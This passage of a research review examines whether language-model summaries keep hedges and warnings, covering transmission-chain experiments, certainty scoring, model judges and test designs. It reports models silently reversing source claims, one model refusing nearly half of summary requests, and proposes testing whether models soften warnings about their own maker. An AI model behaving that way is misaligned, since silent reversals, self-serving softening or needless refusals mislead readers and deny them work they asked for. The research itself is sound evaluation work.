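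A summary softens this warning if it drops the 3 failures, calls them "rare" or adds a reassurance that the company is working on a solution. It sharpens the warning if it says that an accident is likely. The researchers should replace all the names with "the company" and "the system" before anyone scores the summaries. Otherwise, a model judge might favor its own maker, and a human judge might expect the model to do so.

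A simple difference between two companies would not prove favoritism. Suppose model A, made by company A, softens 30% of warnings about its own maker and 20% of warnings about company B. That looks bad for model A. But if model B shows the same percentages for the same two companies, then both models are gentler with company A, perhaps because it has a better reputation. Testing both models on both companies separates these explanations:

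own-maker effect = average softening of warnings about a model's own maker − average softening of warnings about the other company.

| Invented results | Warnings about company A | Warnings about company B | Own-maker effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputation** | | | 0 points |
| Model A | 30% | 20% | |
| Model B | 30% | 20% | |
| **Favoritism** | | | 10 points |
| Model A | 30% | 20% | |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | |

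In the first case, the average for a model's own maker is (30 + 20) ÷ 2 = 25%, and the average for the other company is also 25%. In the second, the averages are 30% and 20%. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect, researchers would need roughly 150 summaries for each combination of model and company, or 600 in all. The summaries would have to cover many different warnings, because 150 summaries of the same paragraph mostly repeat one observation.

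Comparing technologies is harder than comparing companies because a model might soften a warning about AI more than one about a chemical plant simply because it rates the AI warning as less plausible. The summary would still be unfaithful to the source, but this would not be special treatment of AI. It would help to ask the models whether they agree with each warning, as Belem, Kelly and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the statements in their climate and vaccine headlines. The models' plausibility ratings are the likely cause if they soften every implausible warning to the same degree across technologies. If they soften AI warnings more than equally plausible warnings about chemical plants, something about the subject itself matters.

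The test should also include reassurances, such as "Engineers found no sign of a fault in 50 runs," because a model that weakens warnings may be weakening all strong claims equally. If it weakens only the warnings about its maker and repeats the reassurances at full strength, its summaries make the company look safer than the source did.

The same method would work for climate findings. Researchers could take a sentence that the IPCC rated "very high confidence", change the label to "low confidence" and ask a model to summarize it. A faithful summary would report low confidence, even if this contradicted what the model had learned about the experts' view. A summary that restored the original rating or dropped the label would show that the model was relying on its prior knowledge of the subject instead of the text.

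## What happens when one model summarizes another

One model may summarize a news story, and a second model may then use that summary to answer a question without seeing the story. Small changes can add up with each step. In chains of 100 rewrites, hedged and overconfident texts about the same topic ended up sounding about equally confident. In shorter chains, medical sentences mostly became firmer. Both results can be right, but they don't yet show that models move every text toward the same level of confidence.

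### From chains of people to chains of models

In 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the transmission chain, an experiment with people that resembles the children's game of telephone. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a study of stories with negative, disgusting or threatening details, used short chains of three people and describes that length as standard. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, people pass on negative information more readily than positive.

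In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT summarize material from earlier studies of people. Its summaries favored much the same content as people's retellings, including negative and threat-related details. This preference should make summaries more likely to keep warnings.

However, Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted only which details of the original remained. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, 1,068 people rated the emotion of whole retellings, including anything the reteller had invented. Emotion stayed stable along the chains, whether people or ChatGPT retold the story. The study suggests that retellers may keep the negative details and add new material that balances them. A warning could therefore survive while the text around it becomes more reassuring.

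Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models that are now old. They measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, but not certainty. Their main contribution is a way to measure whether different texts converge. They fit a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final score = I + s × initial score.

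Differences between the texts persist if s is 1, and all texts end at the same score if s is 0. The texts move toward a score of I / (1 − s), and the strength of this pull is 1 − s.

Perez and colleagues found some pull in every combination of model, task and property. That result alone is limited evidence, because any s between 0 and 1 counts as a pull, and noise in the initial scores tends to lower s. The differences between conditions are more useful. The pull was weakest when the models were told to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they could continue it freely. The end point also depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

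### One news story, rewritten 100 times

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used the same design to study facts, certainty, opposing views, political arguments and emotion. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a text with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent," then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction. After 100 such steps, they asked the model to share the information with a human reader. They ran 100 separate chains for each text.

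The wording of the instruction matters because a model asked to pick out "the important parts" 100 times in a row is being told to cut each time, even when little is left.

The first study used an invented 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Of the 26 details the researchers tracked, an average of 8.8 (34%) remained at the end, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words, so the final versions contained about 18 tracked details per 100 words, compared with about 13 in the article.

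The chance of finding a hedge fell to half after a single rewrite, while the name of the city survived in every chain. But the researchers tracked only two hedges, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns", and the second is hardly a hedge. The result is a reason to expect hedges to be lost early, but it doesn't establish a general rate.

One of the final versions shows a different kind of change. In the article, a councilman who had voted against the library project argued that the schedule was unrealistic and costs were likely to rise. He pointed to an earlier parks project that went 40% over budget. In that final version, the library project faced "a high probability of schedule delays and potential budget overruns of up to 40%".

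This version still has a hedge, "potential", but no longer mentions the councilman. It presents an opponent's opinion as a fact about the project, and another project's overrun as a forecast for this one. Ghafouri and Ferrara argue that lost hedges turn tentative claims into firm ones. In this example, the lost attribution distorted the meaning more. After 100 rewrites, the warning is still there and is sharper than the original.

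For each of the five studies, the researchers also recruited about 200 people to read either the original text or a final version. Readers of the original article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. The gap came from facts missing from the text rather than from worse memory. Among readers of the final version, 78% and 88% answered correctly about the two facts it still contained, but only 2% and 1% did so about the two it had lost, the number of new jobs and the name of the critic. One option on the jobs question was that the article didn't provide the information, which was true of the final version but counted as wrong.

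### Ten texts about sweeteners

The certainty study used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most hedged text called the connection "speculative", and the most extreme called weight loss a "biological certainty". Ghafouri and Ferrara scored how assertive each text sounded, from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (absolute certainty).

| Source texts | Initial score | Change after 100 rewrites |
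|---|---|---|
| Four hedged texts | 2.4 to 4.1 | +0.5 to +1.8 |
| Five assertive texts | 5.8 to 7.2 | −1.3 to −2.6 |

All ten texts, including a balanced one in the middle, ended close to 4.4. The range of averages shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6. The gap between the more hedged half and the more assertive half fell from 3.06 points to 0.25, so s is about 0.25 ÷ 3.06 = 0.08. By the measure of Perez and colleagues, the pull has a strength of 0.92 out of 1.

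The assertive texts changed more than the hedged ones, which Ghafouri and Ferrara take as a sign that the model penalizes overclaiming more than underclaiming. A simpler explanation is that the assertive texts started further from 4.4, the score both groups moved toward. The most assertive began 2.8 points above it, and the most hedged began 2.0 points below.

The final texts suggest that very different changes can produce similar scores. One assertive text called it "an irrefutable fact" that sweeteners cause weight loss. After the chain, it had become a single sentence about how people use sweeteners to reduce calories and manage their weight. That sentence is unhedged, but the claim that sweeteners cause weight loss is gone, so the change is omission rather than certainty deflation in the terms used here.

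In one of the hedged texts, a vague possibility also became a specific mechanism attributed to research. The original called any effect on weight "merely hypothetical" and mentioned that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The final version kept the main hedge, calling the overall effect on weight "inconclusive", but it cited "recent research" and said that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. A reader would come away more doubtful about sweeteners than the source justified.

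People who read the final versions found them more credible than the originals, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for the hedged text and 0.9 for the assertive one. They also thought the level of confidence was more appropriate. This is weak evidence that readers trust texts more after models have passed them along, because the originals were so exaggerated. Few people would trust a text that calls sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar" or its own conclusions "beyond question", and almost any competent edit would have improved it. The extra credibility did not make readers more willing to use sweeteners.

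### Opposing views become a list of topics

A third study began with a text that gave three views on how much access organizations should have to personal data. One stressed the benefits of access, one the risks and one the effect on trust. After 100 steps, the texts contained an average of 0.91 of the three views, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off had fallen from 100% to 59%.

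The 0.91 probably overstates the loss, because Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a view as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared. The final version they showed readers still covers benefits, risks and trust, but it presents them as a numbered list of things to balance and no longer mentions that people disagree. Readers' rating of how fairly the text presented multiple perspectives fell from 5.9 to 4.9 out of 7.

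The fourth study tested which political arguments survive when they compete in one text. In a dispute over inviting a controversial speaker to a university, the strong arguments were free speech and physical safety, and the weak ones were educational value and the university's reputation. Ghafouri and Ferrara report that the strong arguments survived better, with more of their key phrases appearing in the final texts.

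The list of phrases may explain most of this result. Each argument had eight phrases, and the final version shown to readers only names the four considerations. The label "Physical Safety" matches two of the eight phrases for that argument, "physical safety" and "safety", so it scores 25%. "Free Expression" also matches two, while "Educational Value" and "Institutional Reputation" match one each and score 12.5%. A bare list of labels would give the strong arguments a lead of 12.5 percentage points, close to the actual average of 13.3, so the chains may have reduced all four arguments to their names.

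Readers of this bare list still rated safety as more important than readers of the original did (4.4 versus 4.0 out of 5). The original included a warning that such events have led to violent confrontations, but the final version has no mention of violence. The researchers tested eight outcomes, so this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a topic label can leave readers more concerned about a danger than a detailed warning that appears among other arguments.

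### Anxiety lasts until the model writes for a person

The last study followed social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle. As with the climate tweets, rewriting muted strong emotion. The two most emotional posts lost more than 3 points on a seven-point intensity scale, while the other three lost about 1.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then tested five posts that each expressed a different emotion. A model judge named the main emotion in each version.

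| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 100 rewrites | After the final rewrite for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety remained almost unchanged after 100 rewrites for other agents, but a single rewrite for a human reader then removed it from most of the texts. In 55% of cases, the judge identified hope instead.

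The judge had to choose one of the five emotions and could not answer "neutral", so it may have labeled some calm texts as hopeful. That can't fully explain the result, because the judge also rated the tone from negative to positive, and the average for the anxious post moved from clearly negative to slightly positive. A model may well try to encourage someone nervous about a new job, but it might treat a frightened report about a gas leak differently, and the experiment included nothing like that. Still, the result suggests that models in a chain can relay an alarming message faithfully until one of them softens it when presenting it to a person.

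These chains also invented things. One post gave March 15 as the writer's last day at the old job. A final version made that date the first day at the new job and said the writer was looking for an apartment near a light rail line, which the post didn't mention. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude from the library article that chains delete information without replacing it, but that doesn't hold for this post.

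### Five paraphrases of a medical finding

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues ran much shorter chains on real sentences from scientific papers and the findings sections of chest X-ray reports. Each of five models paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased its own paraphrase, up to five times. A model judge compared every version with the original.

For the scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase, and the rates then leveled off. For the radiology sentences, the share that became more certain kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, and the increase across the models was 13 to 20 percentage points. The share that became less certain stayed flat, below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3.

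In one example, the original wording was that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions, which are small amounts of fluid around the lungs. This became "may be present" in a later version and "are present" in a still later one. Only the last change affects the meaning much. Belem and colleagues also found that once a radiology sentence had become firmer than its source, it rarely changed back, while sentences that had become milder were more likely to become firmer later.

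The rise is slower than simple repetition would produce. If every sentence had the same 20% chance of becoming firmer at each step and never changed back, the share after five steps would be

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

The actual figure of 40% implies that many sentences are stable. This makes sense because the researchers chose half of the radiology sentences for sounding certain, and a sentence like "The right lung is clear" contains no hedge to remove.

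To explain why the scientific findings leveled off, Belem and colleagues point out that the radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words, so there was more left to remove after the first step. Part of that difference comes from their sampling, since they picked half of the radiology sentences for their uncertain wording. The prompts also differed. For scientific findings, the models had to avoid copying phrases from the source, which forced them to replace most of the wording immediately. For radiology, they only had to paraphrase the sentence. The contrast may therefore reflect the prompts as much as the subject.

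As with the clinical notes, losing hedges probably sharpens most of these reports, but not all. In one sentence from the sample, the radiologist writes that a finding "could potentially be projectional", meaning it may come from the angle of the X-ray and not from disease. Without the hedge, the sentence would rule out disease when the radiologist had not.

### Do models pull every text toward moderate confidence?

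Confidence moved in both directions in the sweetener chains and mostly in one direction in the radiology chains. Both results could occur if a model has a preferred level of confidence and moves every text toward it. Hedged sources would become firmer and overconfident ones milder, so the overall result would depend on the mix of sources. Half of the sweetener texts were overconfident by design, whereas radiologists rarely use words like "undeniably." If Ghafouri and Ferrara had used only the four hedged sweetener texts, they would have reported only certainty inflation.

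Models might instead remove both hedges and emphatic words and leave a plain statement, which would produce much the same results. The two explanations predict different summaries of sources that are already plain.

| Source | If models prefer moderate confidence | If models prefer plain statements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged ("could be") | Firmer | Firmer | Firmer in both experiments |
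| Plain ("The right lung is clear") | Milder | No change | Rarely milder in radiology |
| Emphatic ("an irrefutable fact") | Milder | Milder | Milder in the sweetener chains |

The radiology results favor the second explanation. With repeated paraphrasing, the rate of inflation rose but the rate of deflation stayed flat. If the models were moving sentences toward a moderate tone, they should also have added more and more doubt to the firm ones.

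The scientific findings fit the first explanation better. Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty. In one rewrite, four of the five models made 50 to 75% of the least certain quarter sound more certain, and 20 to 50% of the most certain quarter sound less certain. Many of the sentences in the most certain quarter were plain reports of measurements, with no emphatic words to remove.

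However, some movement toward the middle would occur even without any preference. The most hedged sentence in a collection can hardly become more hedged, and some of the extreme rankings are due to chance, as with the climate tweets. Neither explanation fits the result that the Claude and Gemini models in the study by Belem and colleagues made about 20% of the most certain scientific findings even firmer, for example by changing "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

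If a preferred level exists, it probably differs between models. In radiology, Llama 3.3 made sentences milder more often than firmer, while the other four models did the opposite. In the earlier chains of Perez and colleagues, texts also ended at different lengths and levels of positivity depending on the model. The score of 4.4 therefore describes Gemini 3.0 Flash with one instruction, which was looser than a request to paraphrase. Looser instructions produced a stronger pull toward a preferred level in the earlier chains.

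The topic could matter as well. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 1,000 chains for the certainty study, but they all began with ten texts about sweeteners, so the result is precise but may not hold for other topics. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites a theory of human learning that offers a reason for caution. When each learner sees only the previous learner's output, what survives drifts toward what the learners already expected. Gemini may expect a moderate tone in a text about sweeteners and weight, but it might expect a much firmer one in a text about smoking and cancer. However, Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between models' beliefs about scientific claims and how single rewrites changed those claims.

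A model that tends toward moderate confidence would weaken "Smoking causes lung cancer" after enough rewrites, while a model that tends toward plain statements would leave it unchanged. Both would make "The drug may damage the liver" firmer. Researchers could test which tendency a model has by sending hedged, plain and emphatic versions of the same warning through a chain of rewrites, on several topics and with several models. Five steps would probably be enough, because both experiments found large changes early, and few real summaries will pass through 100 models before someone reads them.

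## How to measure whether hedges and warnings survive

A good test of a summarizer checks whether and how each claim in the source appears in the summary. It scores omission, certainty and severity separately, because a summary can keep every hedge and still leave out the most serious warning. None of the available tools does all of this well. Counts of hedge words miss much of the doubt in a text, scores from older automatic metrics barely change when a summary makes a claim firmer, and some model judges give an answer a lower score just because it contains a hedge.

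### Following each claim into the summary

Researchers first need sources with enough hedges to test whether summaries keep them. A random sample of sentences may contain few. Pei and Jurgens cite an earlier study in which 87% of the labeled material was very certain, so they made sure that half of their first 1,000 findings contained at least one word from a list of hedges.

The next step is to split each source into claims and keep every hedge with the claim it qualifies. A hedge that qualifies several claims belongs with each of them. For example, if a report ends with "All of these results are preliminary", a summary that drops this sentence makes every result sound more certain.

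The researchers then look for each claim in the summary and, if they find it, compare its certainty and severity with those in the source. Severity means how bad the described harm is, regardless of how likely it is. Suppose a drug leaflet makes the three claims in the first column below, and the summary reads "The drug causes liver problems but does not affect the heart."

| Claim in the source | In the summary? | Certainty | Severity |
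|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may cause fatal liver damage | Yes | Higher | Lower |
| The drug did not appear to affect the heart | Yes | Higher | Same |
| Patients whose skin turns yellow should stop taking the drug | No | Not scored | Not scored |

The summary states the liver claim more firmly than the leaflet does, but "liver problems" sounds much milder than "fatal liver damage". A test that scored only certainty would detect the increase in certainty but not the loss of the word "fatal". A study of overgeneralization would also need a column for the people and situations that each claim covers.

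Claims in the source have to be matched to claims in the summary by meaning. A search for listed phrases, like the one in the study of clinical notes, can miss a paraphrase, and a similarity score like BERTScore can't show which claim is missing. Belem and colleagues mostly tested single sentences, but they also tried whole documents, where a model judge found the counterpart of each source claim before comparing certainty. They checked the judge on 160 medical rewrites with known changes and found that it generally got the direction of the change right, but they regard the results as preliminary.

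Many tests of faithfulness start from the summary and check it against the source. A prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), for example, instructs a judge to check whether the source supports every factual claim in a given sentence of the summary. The judge never scores an omitted warning, because it doesn't appear in any of those sentences. The prompt also allows stylistic paraphrasing, so a judge might treat a missing "may" as a matter of style.

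The guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a summary sentence as consistent even if it omits details or uses broader terms. This suits a general check, since every summary omits details, but it means a sentence could pass after losing the dose, the duration and the age of the patients.

*EpiNarrate* (2026), which concerns summaries of disease projections, scores accuracy and coverage separately. Accuracy is the number of verified numerical claims divided by all the numerical claims in the summary, so a summary whose 30 numbers are all correct gets 100% whatever it leaves out. Coverage measures how many of the findings in a reference report the summary includes. A test of warnings also needs both checks, because a summarizer can leave out a warning or add a reassurance that isn't in the source.

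Scores for omission and certainty don't cover every way a summary can change a claim. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize documents that presented a claim as the result of a large study. They used eight labels for the responses, including faithful summaries, added hedges, corrections, refusals and silent reversals, in which the summary reports the opposite of the source without saying so.

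The models differed widely when the documents made false or prejudiced claims about health, science or social groups. One version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed 46.9% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 1.3% but refused to summarize 46.6%. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer in 24.4% of cases. Zahraei and colleagues reasonably count these summaries as faithful, because a reader can tell the source's claim from the model's opinion of it. A refusal is annoying, but the reader knows about it, whereas a silent reversal leaves the reader believing the opposite of what the source said. A single rate of unfaithfulness would therefore hide the most important difference between these models.

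### A hundred claims with no net change in alarm

Suppose a set of sources contains 50 hedged claims of danger, such as "The drug may damage the liver", and 50 hedged reassurances, such as "The drug appears safe". In each group, a model makes 15 claims firmer and 5 weaker.

| | Firmer | Weaker | Unchanged | Net change in alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dangers | 15 | 5 | 30 | 15 − 5 = +10 |
| 50 reassurances | 15 | 5 | 30 | 5 − 15 = −10 |
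| **All 100 claims** | **30** | **10** | **60** | **0** |

The model made statements more certain three times as often as it made them less certain, so it clearly inflates certainty. But the firmer reassurances exactly offset the firmer warnings, leaving no net change in alarm.

A net change of zero doesn't mean that the summaries are faithful either, since 40 of the 100 claims changed. A patient who reads that the drug "damages the liver" isn't helped when another patient reads that a different drug "is safe". When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the original certainty of scientific findings, rises and falls in certainty became about equally common, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed it. A study should therefore report the rises and falls separately, as well as the difference between them.

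Now suppose the summaries also omit 10 of the 30 unchanged dangers and 2 of the 30 unchanged reassurances. The certainty of the remaining 88 claims still rises in 30 cases and falls in 10, and their net effect on alarm is still zero. A score based on retained claims therefore can't detect that the summaries have become less alarming by leaving out mostly bad news. If an omission counts as one step, like a change in certainty, then

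net change in alarm = (dangers firmer − dangers weaker) − (reassurances firmer − reassurances weaker) − (dangers omitted − reassurances omitted)

= 10 − 10 − 8 = −8.

Leaving out a warning probably matters more than weakening it slightly, so an omission may deserve to count as more than one step. The result would be negative for any positive weight given to omissions. If dangers and reassurances were equally likely to be omitted, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 3% of the time. But real claims from the same source are not independent, so a real study would need more omissions than this to be convincing.

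### Counting hedge words

The easiest method is to count words such as "may" and "possibly" in the source and the summary. Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025) explain in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* why such counts often fail. A word that expresses doubt in one sentence can mean something else in another, as when "may" gives permission in "Patients may leave the hospital." Counts also miss doubt expressed without the usual words.

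It also matters whose doubt a hedge reports. A paper might begin "It was unclear whether the drug harms the liver" and go on to show that it does. A summary that drops the first sentence loses a hedge but reports the result just as accurately.

Ningrum and colleagues built a tool to detect uncertainty in text. It looks for word patterns, analyzes complex sentences and checks whether the uncertainty comes from an article's authors or from earlier studies. It was 80.8% accurate on 975 sentences from scientific articles, which was better than the language models they compared it with. But it classifies only whether a sentence expresses uncertainty, so it would miss a summary changing "might" to "very probably", because both sentences count as uncertain.

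Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, matched the expressions in each summary to those in the source. GPT-4 summarized 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog in up to 200 words each. It then tagged expressions of uncertainty in the articles and the summaries as one of five types, such as possibility ("It may be raining"), belief ("He believes that…") or condition ("If it rains…"). For each tag in a summary, a program found the most similar passage in the article and checked whether that passage had a tag of the same type:

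precision = matched tags in the summaries ÷ all tags in the summaries = 426 ÷ 632 = 67%

recall = matched tags in the summaries ÷ tags in the matched passages of the articles = 426 ÷ 865 = 49%

About 30% of the 1,425 uncertainty tags in the articles survived in the summaries. The recall is higher, at about half, because it leaves out the 560 tags in passages that the program didn't match to a summary. Much of the loss is unavoidable, since the summaries were less than a quarter as long as the articles. The summaries had about 2.7 tags per 100 words and the articles about 1.5, so comparing these rates alone would have suggested that GPT-4 added uncertainty.

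The precision is also hard to interpret because GPT-4 makes tagging errors. On two new articles, linguists found that it identified the type correctly only 76.8% of the time, even after learning from their corrections to other articles. If its errors in articles and summaries were independent, both tags would be right in only 59% of cases (0.768²). Some wrong tags would match by chance, so the precision could be 67% even if the summaries preserved nearly every expression.

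Kolagar and Zarcone acknowledge the problem with tagging and admit that they gave all expressions equal importance. For warnings, a bigger problem is that they matched the type of uncertainty but ignored its strength. "Almost certainly" and "possibly" are the same type, so a summary that replaced one with the other would count as a success.

### Scoring one text at a time

Another approach is to train a program on human ratings of certainty, have it score the source and the summary separately, and subtract one score from the other. The scorer that Pei and Jurgens trained in 2021 correlated at 0.63 with human ratings on their test sentences, and at 0.57 on the randomly chosen ones. That was useful for studying averages over thousands of findings, but it's a weak basis for judging whether one summary changed one claim.

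Belem and colleagues tested related scorers on pairs of sentences with a known change in certainty. They had models edit scientific findings slightly to sound more or less certain, then scored both versions. The scorers usually detected drops in certainty, but the typical score for a rise was close to zero. Anyone who used them to study summaries could therefore find many drops and few rises even if both were equally common.

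In one pair, the original said that findings "suggested" the importance of a process in the liver, and the edited version said that they "strongly support" it. A scorer based on Pei and Jurgens' data gave the original a 0.997 probability of belonging in the category "certain" and the edited version 0.999. The original's score was already so close to 1 that stronger wording could hardly raise it.

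Asking a modern language model to score certainty from 0 to 1 didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 nano often gave both versions the same score, and the typical difference was again about zero. It's hard to say whether a sentence's certainty is 0.8 or 0.9 with nothing to compare it to.

A judge that sees both texts together does much better. In the same kind of test, GPT-5.4 mini chose the right direction for 91 of 100 sentences that had become firmer and 99 of 100 that had become weaker. It also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain, so a low measured rate of changes in certainty could be mostly judge error.

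### Checklists for a model judge

A checklist replaces one broad question about faithfulness with many narrow ones. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 30 questions about summaries, six of them about certainty, and then answer each on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Question, in short | Would it detect a claim that became too weak? |
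|---|---|
| Does the summary present a tentative claim as certain? | No |
| Does it add unsupported confidence or precision, such as "proves"? | No |
| Does it report probabilities and likelihoods accurately? | Yes |
| Does it omit hedges and so overstate a conclusion? | No |
| Does it attribute claims to the same people or studies? | Sometimes |
| Does it turn a hypothesis into an established fact? | No |

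Four of the six test only for overstatement. A summary that weakens "The drug damages the liver" to "The drug may damage the liver" would do well on those four, even though it softens a warning. An easy improvement would be to also ask whether the summary presents a firm claim as tentative.

Sheth and colleagues average the answers within each group of questions. This makes sense only if the judge gives better summaries higher scores on every question. If it applies the scale literally, a high score on the first question means a bad summary and a high score on the third means a good one, so the two would partly cancel out.

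The checklist did help with general faithfulness. People had labeled news summaries in eight languages as faithful or unfaithful, and the researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two groups. Guessing would score 50%. Qwen3 235B, an open model, scored 70.1% when it judged the summaries directly and 74.9% when a small program trained on English examples combined its answers to the checklist. When the model combined the answers itself, it scored 74.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from the questions.

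This improvement is modest, and Sheth and colleagues don't report how well the six certainty questions work on their own. They apply the questions to the summary as a whole, so a summary with ten claims could make one dangerous change and still get a good score. Applying the questions to each claim would be better. Omitted warnings would also need their own question. The closest of the 30 is whether the summary leaves out an important condition, limitation or exception.

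### Judges that penalize hedges

Even a judge given good questions may respond to the hedge itself. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave five models a question, a reference answer and another answer to grade. They then added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the answers without changing the facts. The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

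| Judge | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

People who graded 100 of the answers were almost as accurate with hedges (87.0%) as without them (87.3%). Their task was to grade correctness, and the correct answer was still there, although some hedges were strong enough, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", that a strict judge could argue the response isn't really an answer.

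GPT-4 Turbo partly showed the opposite bias. Hedges made it slightly more likely to accept GPT-4's answers, including wrong ones, so researchers can't use the same adjustment to correct for bias in every judge.

In another test, Llama 3 70B compared responses from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It picked GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. A similar judge comparing two summaries might pick the one that wrongly left out the source's hedges.

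These judges are old, and the experiments didn't involve summaries, so current judges may do better. A simple check would give a judge two sources that differ only in certainty, such as "The drug may damage the liver" and "The drug damages the liver", and offer the same two sentences as possible summaries of each. A good judge should choose the hedged summary for the hedged source and the firm summary for the firm one. A judge that chooses the firm summary both times is biased against hedges.

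### Asking readers

The most direct way to find out what a summary conveys is to ask people who have read it. Belem, Kelly and colleagues studied phrases such as "unlikely" by asking participants what probability the speaker had in mind, on a scale from 0 to 100. They told participants not to give their own opinion, and chose statements that participants couldn't check, such as whether someone's boss has two pets. The same question would work for summaries, and using an invented drug name would keep readers from checking the claims.

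One group would read the source and another the summary, because people who read both might remember the source's wording. Each group would answer three questions:

- According to the text, how likely is the drug to damage the liver?
- How serious would the damage be?
- How worried would you be about taking the drug?

The first two questions match the certainty and severity scores, and the third shows how the two combine. In the leaflet example, readers of the summary might think liver damage more likely but less serious, and only their answers to the third question would show whether they were more worried overall.

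If readers' answers typically vary by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, researchers would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 250 in each group. Surveying that many people for every summary is too expensive, so researchers could check the model judge against reader surveys on a sample of summaries, then use the judge for the rest.

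Another check is to have people rate the wording, but raters often disagree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the trained raters in Pei and Jurgens's study reached 0.67, while the people Belem and colleagues recruited online to compare two texts reached about 0.25. The tasks differed, so training may not explain the whole gap. Still, the average of several raters is a better standard for testing a model judge than a single online rater, whose ratings are a poor one.

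### Making the comparison fair

An uneven mix of hedged and assertive source claims can make a model look biased when it isn't. Suppose a model makes 30% of hedged claims firmer and 30% of assertive claims weaker. With 50 of each, certainty rises in 15 cases and falls in 15. With 90 hedged claims and 10 assertive ones, certainty rises in 27 cases and falls in 3, so the same model appears to raise certainty nine times as often as it lowers it. Researchers should therefore use equal numbers of hedged and assertive claims, both among claims of danger and among reassurances.

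The summaries being compared also need to be similar in length. A 50-word summary will omit more warnings than a 200-word summary even if both models choose equally well what to include, and a strict word limit also makes hedges easy to cut. Belem and colleagues found that differences in length didn't fully explain why models made scientific findings sound firmer, but a test of omission would depend much more on length. Researchers can also compare the omission rate for warnings with the rate for other claims in the same summaries. If a model omits 60% of the warnings and 60% of the other claims, it isn't omitting warnings disproportionately.

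To compare models with people, a study should have people summarize the same texts under the same instructions and word limit as the models. When Belem and colleagues scored existing news sentences written by journalists, 23.9% differed in certainty from the scientific finding, compared with 44 to 75% of sentences by models asked to write for a newspaper. This suggests the models did worse, but Belem and colleagues say the comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had more context and different goals.

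The test should cover several topics and include claims that the models are likely to disbelieve. Zahraei and colleagues used pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim, much like those in the swap test for AI warnings. Given a plain request for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 99% of the documents that agreed with what it believed and 67% of those that didn't. A test of only well-established facts would have missed most of its failures.

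Some warnings matter much more than others. In the example with 100 claims, suppose one of the 10 omitted dangers is fatal liver damage and the rest are minor side effects. If the fatal risk has a weight of 10 and every other omitted claim has a weight of 1, the summaries lose 19 points of danger and 2 points of reassurance, for a net change of −17 instead of −8. The weight of 10 is arbitrary, so researchers should ask doctors or other experts to set the weights before anyone sees the summaries. They should also report how many of the most severe warnings are missing, because exaggerating ten mild risks could cancel out one missing fatal risk in the total.

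## Causes and remedies: prompts, checks and training

Nobody has established why models change how firmly a text states its claims. They may drop hedges to shorten the text, imitate science news, adjust claims to match what they learned in training, or sound confident because training rewarded it. Each explanation fits some of the evidence. A specific instruction to keep hedges helps, but a general request for accuracy can make summaries worse. Checking and training may work better, but researchers have hardly tested either on summaries.

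### Shorter texts and the style of science news

Belem and colleagues tested the first explanation on single scientific findings, which models either paraphrased or rewrote as a New York Times journalist might. Shorter rewrites were more likely to state the finding too firmly. But after the researchers adjusted for length, similarity of meaning and differences between models, the newspaper versions still inflated certainty more often than the paraphrases.

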